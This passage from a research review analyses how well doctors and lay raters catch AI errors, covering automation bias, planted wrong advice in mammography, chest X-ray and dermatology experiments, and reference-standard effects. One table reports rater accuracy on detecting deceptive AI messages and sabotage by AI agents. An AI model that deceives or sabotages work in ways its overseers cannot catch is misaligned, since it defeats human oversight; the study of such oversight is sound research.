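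This is strong evidence that AI and specialists find the same images hard, but it does not show that dermatologists do no better than chance at telling the network's correct answers from its wrong ones. A dermatologist choosing among eight diagnoses could be wrong and still reject the network's wrong answer, and the kappa values do not measure how often that happened. The comparison is also between images that every network missed and images that every network got right, and dermatologists may find it easier to catch errors that only one network makes. However, the errors that all five networks make are a reasonable guess at what a better system would still get wrong.

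In mammograms, too, lesions that radiologists have difficulty diagnosing are difficult for AI, according to work by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that Amoei and colleagues cite. But a direct test of convergence in medical images would have to compare the same specialists with successively better AI systems over time, and neither study did this.

### A second person who has not seen the advice

If human and AI errors overlap, a second human opinion is also less useful for settling disputes. Berger and colleagues tested the use of second opinions with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI first judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated the procedure by pairing people's unaided answers in the ten datasets. In all ten, it was more accurate than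 showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. For the experienced endoscopists, the gain was 2.2 points. The procedure required a second person to judge 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes in which it was right and 53% of those in which it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.48 and a response bias of about −0.31. For people who saw the AI's advice after answering, the values were 0.43 and 0.63. The tie-breakers, who had no first answer to defend, were thus about as good at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice, but much more likely to side with the AI.

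The estimates of 71% and 47% conflict with some of Berger and colleagues' other results, perhaps because of how their statistical model weights cases. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 17 percentage points less accurate than people alone. Given how often people were right on those cases, this implies that tie-breakers sided with a wrong AI in about 30% of disputes. The same calculation suggests that they sided with a right AI in about 58%. These rates would give tie-breakers a d′ of about 0.73, while the advice-takers' d′ would still be close to 0.5. Tie-breakers therefore seem to discriminate at least as well as advice-takers.

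With either set of rates, tie-breakers correctly settle about 21 of the 34 disputes in every 100 cases, the same number as always siding with the AI would. The tree is therefore about 77% accurate, the same as the AI alone. If errors were independent, it would be about 81% accurate, so the overlap in errors appears to cancel the tree's whole advantage over the AI, at least in the pooled data.

In an earlier paper, Berger and colleagues modelled how the tree performs when decisions overlap to different degrees. When people's decisions correlated strongly both with the AI's and with one another's, the tree did not beat both the AI alone and a majority of three people at any combination of accuracies. In practice, people's decisions are more similar to one another's than to an AI's. As an example, Amoei and colleagues cite Zöller and colleagues (2025), who compared physicians and language models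 on 2,133 written cases and found that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from one another.

### Do errors converge as models improve?

Shi and colleagues provide the largest comparison, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets on matters such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. They recruited 416 non-specialist raters online. For each question, they used the most common answer among three raters as the committee's answer.

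Unaided committees answered 62.5% of questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3% correctly. Committees were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong and about 76% of those it got right. The formula above then gives a d′ of at least 0.38. Sonnet's errors correlated less with human errors (0.41) than with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60), so people added more to Sonnet's answers than a second model did.

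Shi and colleagues also tested Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, on nearly the same questions. The accuracies they report make it possible to calculate how often unaided committees were right on each model's errors. The next table compares Qwen with whichever of Sonnet and Gemini was more accurate on the task:

| Task | Committee accuracy | Qwen accuracy | Committee right on Qwen's errors | Stronger model's accuracy | Committee right on its errors |
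|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 80% | 8% | 80% | 89% | 38% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71% | 62% | 52% | 73% | 40% |
| Safety of robot tasks | 85% | 77% | 60% | 84% | 42% |
| Sabotage by AI agents | 61% | 64% | 55% | 72% | 43% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 40% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Which reply a user preferred | 46% | 41% | 36% | 53% | 36% |
| Deceptive AI messages | 47% | 37% | 27% | 47% | 28% |
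| Fair treatment of groups | 38% | 48% | 33% | 84% | 44% |

If errors were independent, committees would be as accurate on a model's errors as they are overall. On five of the eight tasks, committees were right on a smaller share of the stronger model's errors than of Qwen's. The share was about the same on two tasks and higher on the eighth, where the stronger model made only nine errors. The robot task had two possible answers, so d′ can be calculated directly. It falls from about 1.7 with Qwen to 1.3 with Gemini.

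This pattern supports the idea that a better model's remaining errors are harder for people to catch, but it is not conclusive, because the three models differ in more than accuracy and some error counts are small. On the factual questions, for example, Gemini could search the web and made only 26 errors, while Qwen, which scored 8%, probably had to answer from memory. The researchers also chose datasets on which models still did poorly, so the questions are not a representative sample of everyday work.

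Seeing a model's suggestions made people's errors more like the model's. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons, committees were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7%. On the questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The lower limit for d′ fell from 0.38 to 0.16, which suggests that they became worse at telling Sonnet's correct answers from its incorrect ones, as well as more willing to agree with it.

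In another version, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers. Committee accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, a similar drop. But accuracy on the other questions rose by 11.5 points, and the lower limit for d′ hardly changed, from 0.41 to 0.45. In this version, the raters mainly became more willing to agree with the model. Neither change cleanly measures the effect of advice, because the raters were not randomly assigned to the conditions and the comparison used each model's separate answers instead of the suggestions the raters saw.

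*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found even fewer cases where people could correct the model. The questions included graduate-level science and long reading passages. The lay majority was right on 49.9% of them, compared with 68.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and was right when the model was wrong on only 8.9%. So the majority was right on roughly 29% of the questions the model got wrong and 60% of those it got right. If these had all been yes/no questions, those figures would mean that the majority was worse than chance at telling the model's correct answers from its errors, but many had more than two possible answers.

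The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Average individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. Unlike the raters in Shi and colleagues' study, individuals did not become less accurate on the model's errors, but their accuracy on those questions had little room to fall because it was only about 19% without help. The number of correct majority votes on the model's 76 errors changed little, from 19 to 17.

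### How the reference standard changes the result

Whether experts seem able to spot an AI's errors also depends on how a study defines an error. Some studies treat an expert panel's consensus as the truth, so an AI "error" is any departure from that consensus, which another expert is likely to notice. If the panel and the AI make the same mistake, the AI's answer counts as correct. A biopsy can reveal mistakes that neither the AI nor any expert could see in a medical image.

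Suppose that 1,000 lesions all have biopsy results, and the AI is right on 900. A panel of dermatologists is right on 810 of those 900 and on 50 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. A single dermatologist working alone gives the same answer as the panel on 90% of lesions of every kind. The reference standard then changes the result as follows:

| Reference standard | AI accuracy | Dermatologist accepts correct advice | Dermatologist accepts incorrect advice | d′ |
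|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel agreement | 86% | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Biopsy | 90% | 82% | 50% | 0.92 |

The dermatologist gives the same answers in both rows. When the panel is the standard, the AI appears to make 140 errors, but on 90 of them the AI is right and the panel is wrong. A perfect AI would score only 86%, and the dermatologist would seem to catch 90% of its mistakes. A study that uses the panel as its standard cannot show that an AI is more accurate than the panel, and it makes experts look good at catching AI errors when the AI has become more accurate than they are.

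*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives an example from outside medicine. Journal editors and editorial board members read short summaries of management research and judged which of four tiers of journal each belonged in. The reference standard was the tier of the journal that had published the work, which the researchers treated as a stand-in for how the field values research, not as a measure of its true quality. The editors' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 59.2% for a language model trained on past publications. Individual raters agreed with one another barely more than chance. If the researchers had used the editors' majority vote as the reference standard, the editors would have scored 100% and the model could not have outperformed them.

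Several of the medical datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed use a stronger standard. The colonoscopy study used laboratory examination of tissue, and the study of melanomas and moles used biopsy results. The estimates of discrimination from these datasets therefore include AI errors that experts could not see. However, biopsy results exist only for lesions that somebody decided to sample, so a cancer that looked harmless to everyone may never enter the dataset.

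Mistakes in the reference labels can also make it look as if AI and experts fail on the same cases. Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of cases and the labels are wrong on a different 1%. Half of the AI's apparent errors are then mistakes in the labels. An expert who is right on 80% of cases, with errors independent of the AI's, would seem to be right on only 50% of the AI's errors, because they are marked wrong whenever they answer a mislabeled case correctly. The more accurate the AI, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from bad labels. For some of the difficult images in Cino and colleagues' study, the networks and the dermatologists could both have been right and the label wrong.

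## Radiology: what a wrong AI reading does to the radiologist's own reading

Most of the overlap figures in the previous section come from people who judged a case before they saw the AI's answer. In radiology, software can mark a scan before the radiologist opens it, so the radiologist sees the AI's verdict along with the image. If the verdict changes what radiologists notice, their reading is no longer an independent check on the AI.

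### How advice changes a reading

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Do as AI say* that it could arise in diagnosis when the suggested diagnosis becomes an anchor, or starting point, for the doctor's own judgement. The doctor then looks for features that fit it instead of examining the whole image critically. Doctors usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague, but software can give its answer before they have looked.

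Both false alarms and misses by the AI would mislead a radiologist. When the AI marks a harmless structure, the radiologist examines it with disease in mind and may call a shadow abnormal that they would otherwise have passed as normal. When the AI misses a tumour, there is no mark to draw the radiologist's attention to it. Both effects lower *a*, the expert's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Correct marks raise *b*, the accuracy on the other cases, by drawing attention to real disease. A radiologist can therefore become more accurate overall while becoming worse at catching the AI's errors.

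In an early study, Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two groups of readers, one with older computer-aided detection software and one without. Readers who used the software recognised only 21% of the cancers it had failed to mark, compared with 46% for readers without it, according to the summary in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023).

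### Planted errors in mammograms

The best-known experiment with modern AI is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions, which served as training, were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 incorrect.

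Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the AI's suggestion was incorrect. The least experienced chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms with a correct suggestion and 19.8% of those with an incorrect one. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The last group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

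Because the scale has more than two categories, these figures give only a lower limit on how well the radiologists discriminated correct from incorrect advice. The most experienced group accepted 82.3% of correct advice and rejected at least 45.5% of incorrect advice, so their d′ over all cases was at least 0.8. For the least experienced group, the lower limit is about zero, so they may have followed the supposed AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

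The researchers published no comparison with the same radiologists reading without AI. If the 12 mammograms with incorrect suggestions were harder to rate, part of the fall in accuracy would have happened even without the AI. Difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it, because the errors tended to be in the direction of the AI's suggestion. When the suggested category was too high, the researchers' measure of bias towards it averaged 4.0 for the least experienced radiologists, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the most experienced.

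The AI was also simulated. The researchers chose its errors, and a real system's errors might be easier or harder to spot. It first made ten correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and was then wrong on 30% of the 40 test cases. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead specialists, but not how often a good commercial system would mislead them.

### Planted errors in chest X-rays

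Gaube and colleagues controlled for case difficulty by randomly choosing which cases came with incorrect advice for each participant. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant received correct advice on six cases and incorrect advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

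Of the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis on both cases with incorrect advice, and 28% gave the right diagnosis on both. Of the other physicians, 42% were wrong on both and 17% were right on both. Radiologists were therefore right on about half of these cases, and the other physicians on about 38%. With correct advice, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher for radiologists and 38 points higher for the other physicians.

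The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the same advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but incorrect advice still misled them. Apparent automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to follow advice. The radiologists had some sense of which advice was wrong, since their quality ratings for correct and incorrect advice differed two and a half times as much as the other physicians' ratings did.

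Wrong advice lowered accuracy much more on some X-rays than on others. The drop was especially large on two with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss disease even without AI. This fits the idea that advice directs readers' attention, although the experiment did not measure where they looked.

A later experiment tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, on a similar set of eight chest X-rays, with advice from a simulated AI that was about as accurate as experts in the field. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that the physicians were right in 85% to 93% of cases when the AI was correct and 24% to 26% when it was incorrect, depending on how the AI explained its advice. These figures combine radiologists with other physicians, so they do not show how much specialist training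 helped.

The next table gives the lower limits for d′ over all cases that follow from these experiments:

| Experiment | Readers | Right when advice was correct | Right when advice was incorrect | Lower limit for d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Least experienced radiologists | 80% | 20% | 0.0 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% | 0.2 |
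| Dratsch and colleagues | Most experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% | 0.8 |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Gaube and colleagues | Other physicians | 75% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Applied Radiology | Radiologists and other physicians | 85–93% | 24–26% | 0.4–0.7 |

In each experiment that separates readers by expertise, the more expert group has the higher limit. But readers can tell correct advice from incorrect advice partly because they already know the right answer, and none of the three experiments shows what they would have decided without the AI.

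Bernstein and colleagues measured how a wrong AI reading affects radiologists' own readings. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal" and was wrong on 12 of them, missing four cancers and raising eight false alarms. The researchers left out one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the study.

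On the four cancers that the sham AI called normal, the remaining five radiologists missed the cancer in 2.7% of readings without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% with it. On the eight false alarms, they ordered an unnecessary scan in 51.4% of readings without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% with it. Their accuracy on all 12 AI errors fell from about 65% to between 32% and 39%. Because the same people read the same images, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between easy and hard cases. But the study is small, and the figures for missed cancers come from 20 readings per session.

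The radiologists also became more accurate on X-rays that the sham AI labelled correctly, so at least part of the change came from a greater willingness to accept any advice. The false alarms already overlapped with human error, because the radiologists working alone would have ordered a scan in about half of those cases.

Error rates varied with small changes in the set-up. Radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI drew a box around the areas it flagged as suspicious (20.7%) than when it gave only a label (33.0%). The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on marked images and left more attention for the others. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice could have contributed. Radiologists also followed false alarms slightly more often when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86.0%) than when they believed it would not (80.5%).

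### False alarms from commercial software

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real errors made by a commercial AI system. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of arteries, in 20 brain scans. Each read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI raised at least one false alarm, typically by marking a loop or a widened branch point of a normal vessel. When reading with AI, the radiologists had to look at its marks before the original images.

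The researchers compared how often readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the places the software had wrongly marked:

| Readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three trainees with up to a year of neuroradiology | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Three qualified radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Three qualified neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Only the trainees' ratings changed significantly. Most of the ratings that rose had been confident dismissals without AI, so the marks didn't only affect readings that were already in doubt. Trainees also recommended more follow-up scans. But they gained the most from the software's correct marks, finding 69% of aneurysms without AI and all of them with it.

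The neuroradiologists' resistance to wrong advice is the clearest sign in these experiments that expertise can protect against it, but the evidence comes from only three people and 30 pairs of ratings. The reference standard also favoured them, because two senior neuroradiologists had decided which marks were false alarms, so the errors were ones that specialists of the same kind could recognise. Only one scan was checked against the more definitive catheter examination.

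The study also did not test whether experienced readers notice aneurysms that the software misses, because the software's errors were all false alarms. Many of the readers assumed that the developers had tuned the system to miss very little, and they were not very concerned about missed aneurysms. All three groups read faster with AI, and the neuroradiologists took 118 seconds per scan instead of 154. Two readers said that they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, so a radiologist may recognise a false alarm and still act on it.

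### Radiologists who corrected the AI

Radiologists have handled wrong AI readings better in other studies, mostly when the AI was less accurate than they were. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial fracture detector on 336 X-ray images of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle and unusual in shape. The developers had not trained the detector specifically for such patients, and it was right on 74.8% of examinations. Seven radiologists averaged 83.4% working alone and 90.7% with the AI.

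In 86 disagreements, at least five of the seven radiologists opposed the AI, and they were right in 76 (88%). The AI often failed where specialists succeeded, but this result does not measure how well the radiologists judged its advice, because they made their readings before seeing it. A large majority of seven radiologists is also more reliable than the single radiologist who would check the AI in most clinics.

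The changes that radiologists made in the second round, at least eight weeks later, are more informative. The average radiologist switched to the AI's answer on 31 images where it was right and 6 where it was wrong. Working alone, the average radiologist was wrong on about 52 images, so the AI was right in at most 52 disagreements, and the radiologist accepted its answer in at least 60% of them. The average radiologist was also right on 8 more images than the AI. Since the AI was right in at least 31 disagreements, it must have been wrong in at least 39, and the radiologist accepted its answer in at most 16% of those.

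These limits give a d′ of at least 1.2 over disagreements, well above the 0.43 calculated from the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. The true value may be lower because some changes between sessions would have happened without the AI, as in the colonoscopy data. The reference standard was again the consensus of two specialists, but they had earlier scans and clinical information that the seven radiologists lacked.

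Even in this study, the absence of an AI mark misled radiologists. When they withdrew a mark from a suspected fracture that the AI had not marked, they were wrong 46% of the time, compared with 11% when they added a mark that the AI had made. The share of individual fractures they found fell from 79.9% to 77.1%, while their false alarms fell by more than a third.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied breast screening, where two people commonly read each mammogram. Either the AI or one of five radiologists read first, and four other radiologists then reviewed the mammogram with the first reader's marks in view. The study randomly assigned whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which it was. Laboratory examination confirmed breast cancer in 85 of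 the 220 women, and two years of normal follow-up confirmed that the others did not have it.

The AI found about as many cancers as the human first readers (84% for both) but correctly cleared fewer healthy breasts, 71.5% compared with 84.5%. The final decision was right in 80.8% of cases when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. But after adjustment for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. The researchers conclude that second readers were more willing to overturn the AI's errors than a human reader's. Knowing that the first reader was an AI raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

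Part of the advantage may come from the kind of errors the AI made. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human first reader had. Greater distrust of the AI would lead to more corrections and more dismissals, even if second readers were no better at telling good readings from bad. The researchers point to similar evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening trial, where radiologists deciding jointly whom to recall gave less weight to the AI's marks than to a colleague's.

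Across AI and human first readings, second readers kept 95% of correct readings and 52% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. They corrected 49% of false alarms but only 38% of missed cancers.

### When the AI is more accurate than most radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to addressing what happens when the AI is more accurate than the radiologist. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without AI and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave the probability that each abnormality was present rather than a verdict. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference standard.

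The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a reader rates an abnormality as more likely in a patient who has it than in one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its predictions.

Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. Access to the clinical history did improve it. The AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist, working alone, had been confident that the abnormality was absent.

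To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *v* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *w* × log(odds before seeing the AI)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined independent evidence perfectly would have *v* = 1 and *w* = 1. The estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI's prediction (*v*) and 0.87 on the radiologists' own reading (*w*), so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

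Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of fluid in the lung at 20%, and the AI then makes a prediction that is nine times as likely when fluid is present as when it is absent. If the AI's evidence were independent, the chance should rise to 69%. With the estimated weights, and leaving out the model's constant term, it rises to only about 35%.

In the model that fitted best, radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come largely from the same image. If the AI's prediction is based on a faint shadow that the radiologist has already considered, it may add nothing, in which case the chance should stay at 20%. The radiologist would still raise it to 35% because they counted the shadow twice. A person can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still follow it when they should not. The researchers estimate that this mistake moved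 radiologists in the wrong direction in 21.5% of assessments.

The experiment also shows that radiologists' own readings add useful information even when the AI is more accurate than they are. Among patients to whom the AI gave similar probabilities of an abnormality, radiologists working without it gave higher probabilities to those who had the abnormality. The best statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided readings had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Some of that gain came from the clinical history, which the AI did not have. Radiologists had information they could have used to spot some of the AI's errors, but they failed to use it well once they saw the AI's answer.

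For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction, and few to a radiologist who has. This would keep the radiologist's judgement independent, but no radiologist would review the cases left to the AI.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data from 140 of these radiologists to find out who benefits from AI. The effect varied widely between them, but years of experience, accuracy without AI, previous use of AI tools and specialisation in chest imaging did not predict it. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more only if the researchers used the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, because a radiologist who does badly on a case by chance will usually do better the next time, with or without AI.

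The size of the AI's error mattered much more. Radiologists' average error shrank by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 percentage points of the reference, but grew by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. Yu and colleagues infer that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. The pattern alone does not prove this, because larger AI errors will do more harm to the accuracy of anyone who gives the AI some weight.

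The increase of 16.8 points means that radiologists moved roughly a fifth of the way towards some of the AI's worst predictions, about the same fraction as for its predictions in general. They seem to have given the AI similar weight whether it was nearly right or badly wrong. This comparison is rough because only 371 readings involved such large errors, compared with 176,130 in which the AI was within 20 points.

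Experience offered some protection against wrong AI readings in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, but Yu and colleagues found that it does not predict who benefits from AI. Both can be true because Yu and colleagues averaged the effect over all the AI's predictions, including the correct ones. In the aneurysm study, trainees lost the most from false alarms but also gained the most from correct marks, so their average benefit could be similar to a specialist's.

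Radiologists who catch few of an AI's errors can still get better results with it. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports these final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, so the gain could come from the AI's own accuracy even if radiologists caught few of its errors.

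## Dermatology: whether probabilities and explanations help specialists reject wrong advice

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had information that could have exposed some of the AI's errors, but they used it badly once they saw the AI's predictions. Showing doctors more than the AI's diagnosis might help them judge its advice. Dermatology researchers have tried adding the AI's probabilities, similar images with known diagnoses, heat maps of the areas that influenced the AI, and written explanations.

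### What the extra information would have to reveal

Extra information can raise d′ only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong than when it is right; otherwise, it can only change c.

A probability attached to each verdict can help more, provided that it is usually lower when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 lesions, giving a high probability for 800 verdicts and a low one for the other 200. It gets 760 of the first group and 130 of the second right, for a total of 890. A dermatologist who accepts the 800 high-probability verdicts and diagnoses the other 200 lesions alone, getting 160 of them right, reaches 920. This works only if the dermatologist is more accurate than the AI on lesions where the AI gives a low probability. If those lesions are hard for people too, and the dermatologist gets only 120 right, accepting the AI's verdicts would be better.

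Showing specialists images selected as similar to the patient's lesion can help them spot a wrong diagnosis if the images look unlike the lesion. But if the same network produces the diagnosis and selects the images, the images may be misleading for the same reason that the diagnosis is wrong.

A heat map can help dermatologists reject wrong advice only if it highlights irrelevant areas more often when the AI is wrong. A map that always covers the lesion cannot do this. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, that a heat map shows where the AI found something but not what it found. A dermatologist who sees a suspicious feature in the highlighted area may assume that the AI used it, when the AI was responding to a ruler or a surgical pen mark.

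Written reasons are easier to check if they name features that a dermatologist can look for in the image. They help the dermatologist tell correct verdicts from wrong ones if the named features are missing or irrelevant more often when the verdict is wrong. A system that can write a plausible case for any verdict gives people more reason to agree with its verdicts, whether or not they are right.

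### Probabilities and similar images

Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared several kinds of support in an online experiment with 302 people from 41 countries. Of these, 169 were board-certified dermatologists, 77 were dermatology residents and 38 were general practitioners. They sorted magnified photographs of pigmented lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one kind of support. A neural network supplied three of the four kinds, and the fourth came from earlier answers by 511 people:

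| Support | Effect on accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of people who had chosen each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

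A probability of malignancy was a poor match for the task because it does not identify which of seven diagnoses is right. Participants took much longer to use the similar images because they had to work out a diagnosis from four examples of each of the seven conditions, and over time they tended to ignore the images. Both kinds of support could still help with other tasks, such as deciding whether to take a biopsy.

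Participants who saw the AI's probabilities for all seven diagnoses switched to its first choice more often when that choice had a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. When they kept their own diagnosis, it was usually the AI's second or third choice. This switching pattern would improve discrimination between correct and incorrect advice if the gap between the two probabilities was usually larger when the AI was right. However, the published switching rates do not separate correct from incorrect advice, so d′ cannot be calculated from them.

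The gain in accuracy doesn't show that the probabilities helped people reject wrong advice either. Participants who saw them were about as accurate as the network, which was right on 76.9% of a sample of 600 images, so they could have reached that level by copying its first choice. When Tschandl and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities with the unaided answers of three to five people, accuracy on those 600 images rose to 81.0%. People's own answers, like the radiologists' readings, could therefore have corrected some of the AI's errors.

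The least experienced participants gained the most. They changed their first diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for those with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin. These experts gained 13.4 percentage points on diagnoses they were unsure of and nothing on those they were confident about. A diagnosis counted as confident if the person gave it faster than their own average.

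When experts disagreed with the network's first choice, they switched to it in 30% of cases if they were confident and 54% if they were not. Since confident experts were usually right, their confidence was a useful guide to when to reject advice. The least experienced participants tended to accept contrary advice even when confident. The comparison is imprecise because only 15 of the 302 participants were in the most experienced group.

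Probabilities also let people choose their own balance between missed cancers and false alarms. A verdict of "benign" could mean either a 2% or a 40% chance of cancer. On average, participants who changed between a benign and a malignant diagnosis did so at an AI probability of malignancy below 25%, rather than at 50%. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, a cut-off of 25% suits someone who considers a missed cancer three times as bad as a false alarm.

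### When the probabilities are wrong

Tschandl and colleagues then tested 155 people with the network's output altered on some images so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. Unaltered output raised participants' accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, while altered output lowered it by a median of 6.3 points. The researchers conclude that faulty AI can mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. Only 14 of the 155 had more than ten years' experience, so the size of the loss for experts is uncertain.

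This is not a fair test of whether probabilities help people find errors. A network's confidence can warn of errors if it tends to drop when the network is wrong, but the researchers made the network favour wrong diagnoses on images it had originally got right. Participants had to rely on the lesion and their own confidence. In another respect, the planted errors were easy to spot, because a random wrong diagnosis may be a condition that looks nothing like the lesion, whereas a real network is more likely to confuse conditions that look alike. Anyone who followed every altered output would have got all of those images wrong, so the modest median loss suggests that participants rejected much of the bad advice.

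Tschandl and colleagues also used heat maps, but to teach people rather than to explain each case. The maps showed that the network gave more weight to the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by long exposure to the sun. The researchers reasoned that it might be detecting sun damage nearby, which people often overlook because they concentrate on the lesion. They taught this clue to 189 medical students, whose accuracy on pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The students took the same test twice and there was no control group, so practice may have helped. But doctors can check for this clue in the image without AI, and it could help them recognise a wrong diagnosis as well as make the right one.

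### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

Chanda and colleagues built an AI whose explanations dermatologists could check. It looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It then lists the features and outlines where it found them. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) was 81% on a test set of biopsy-verified melanomas and harmless moles.

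In the study, 116 clinicians, most of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed the same lesions three times: alone, with the AI's verdict, and with the verdict and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the verdict, and 73.2% with both. The last gain could easily be due to chance, but the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%.

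Chanda and colleagues also report how often the clinicians agreed with the AI, both overall and when it was wrong. Taking the AI to be right on about 80% of the images, these figures give the following rates over all cases:

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 81% | 82% |
| Accepted incorrect advice | 63% | 68% |
| d′ | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
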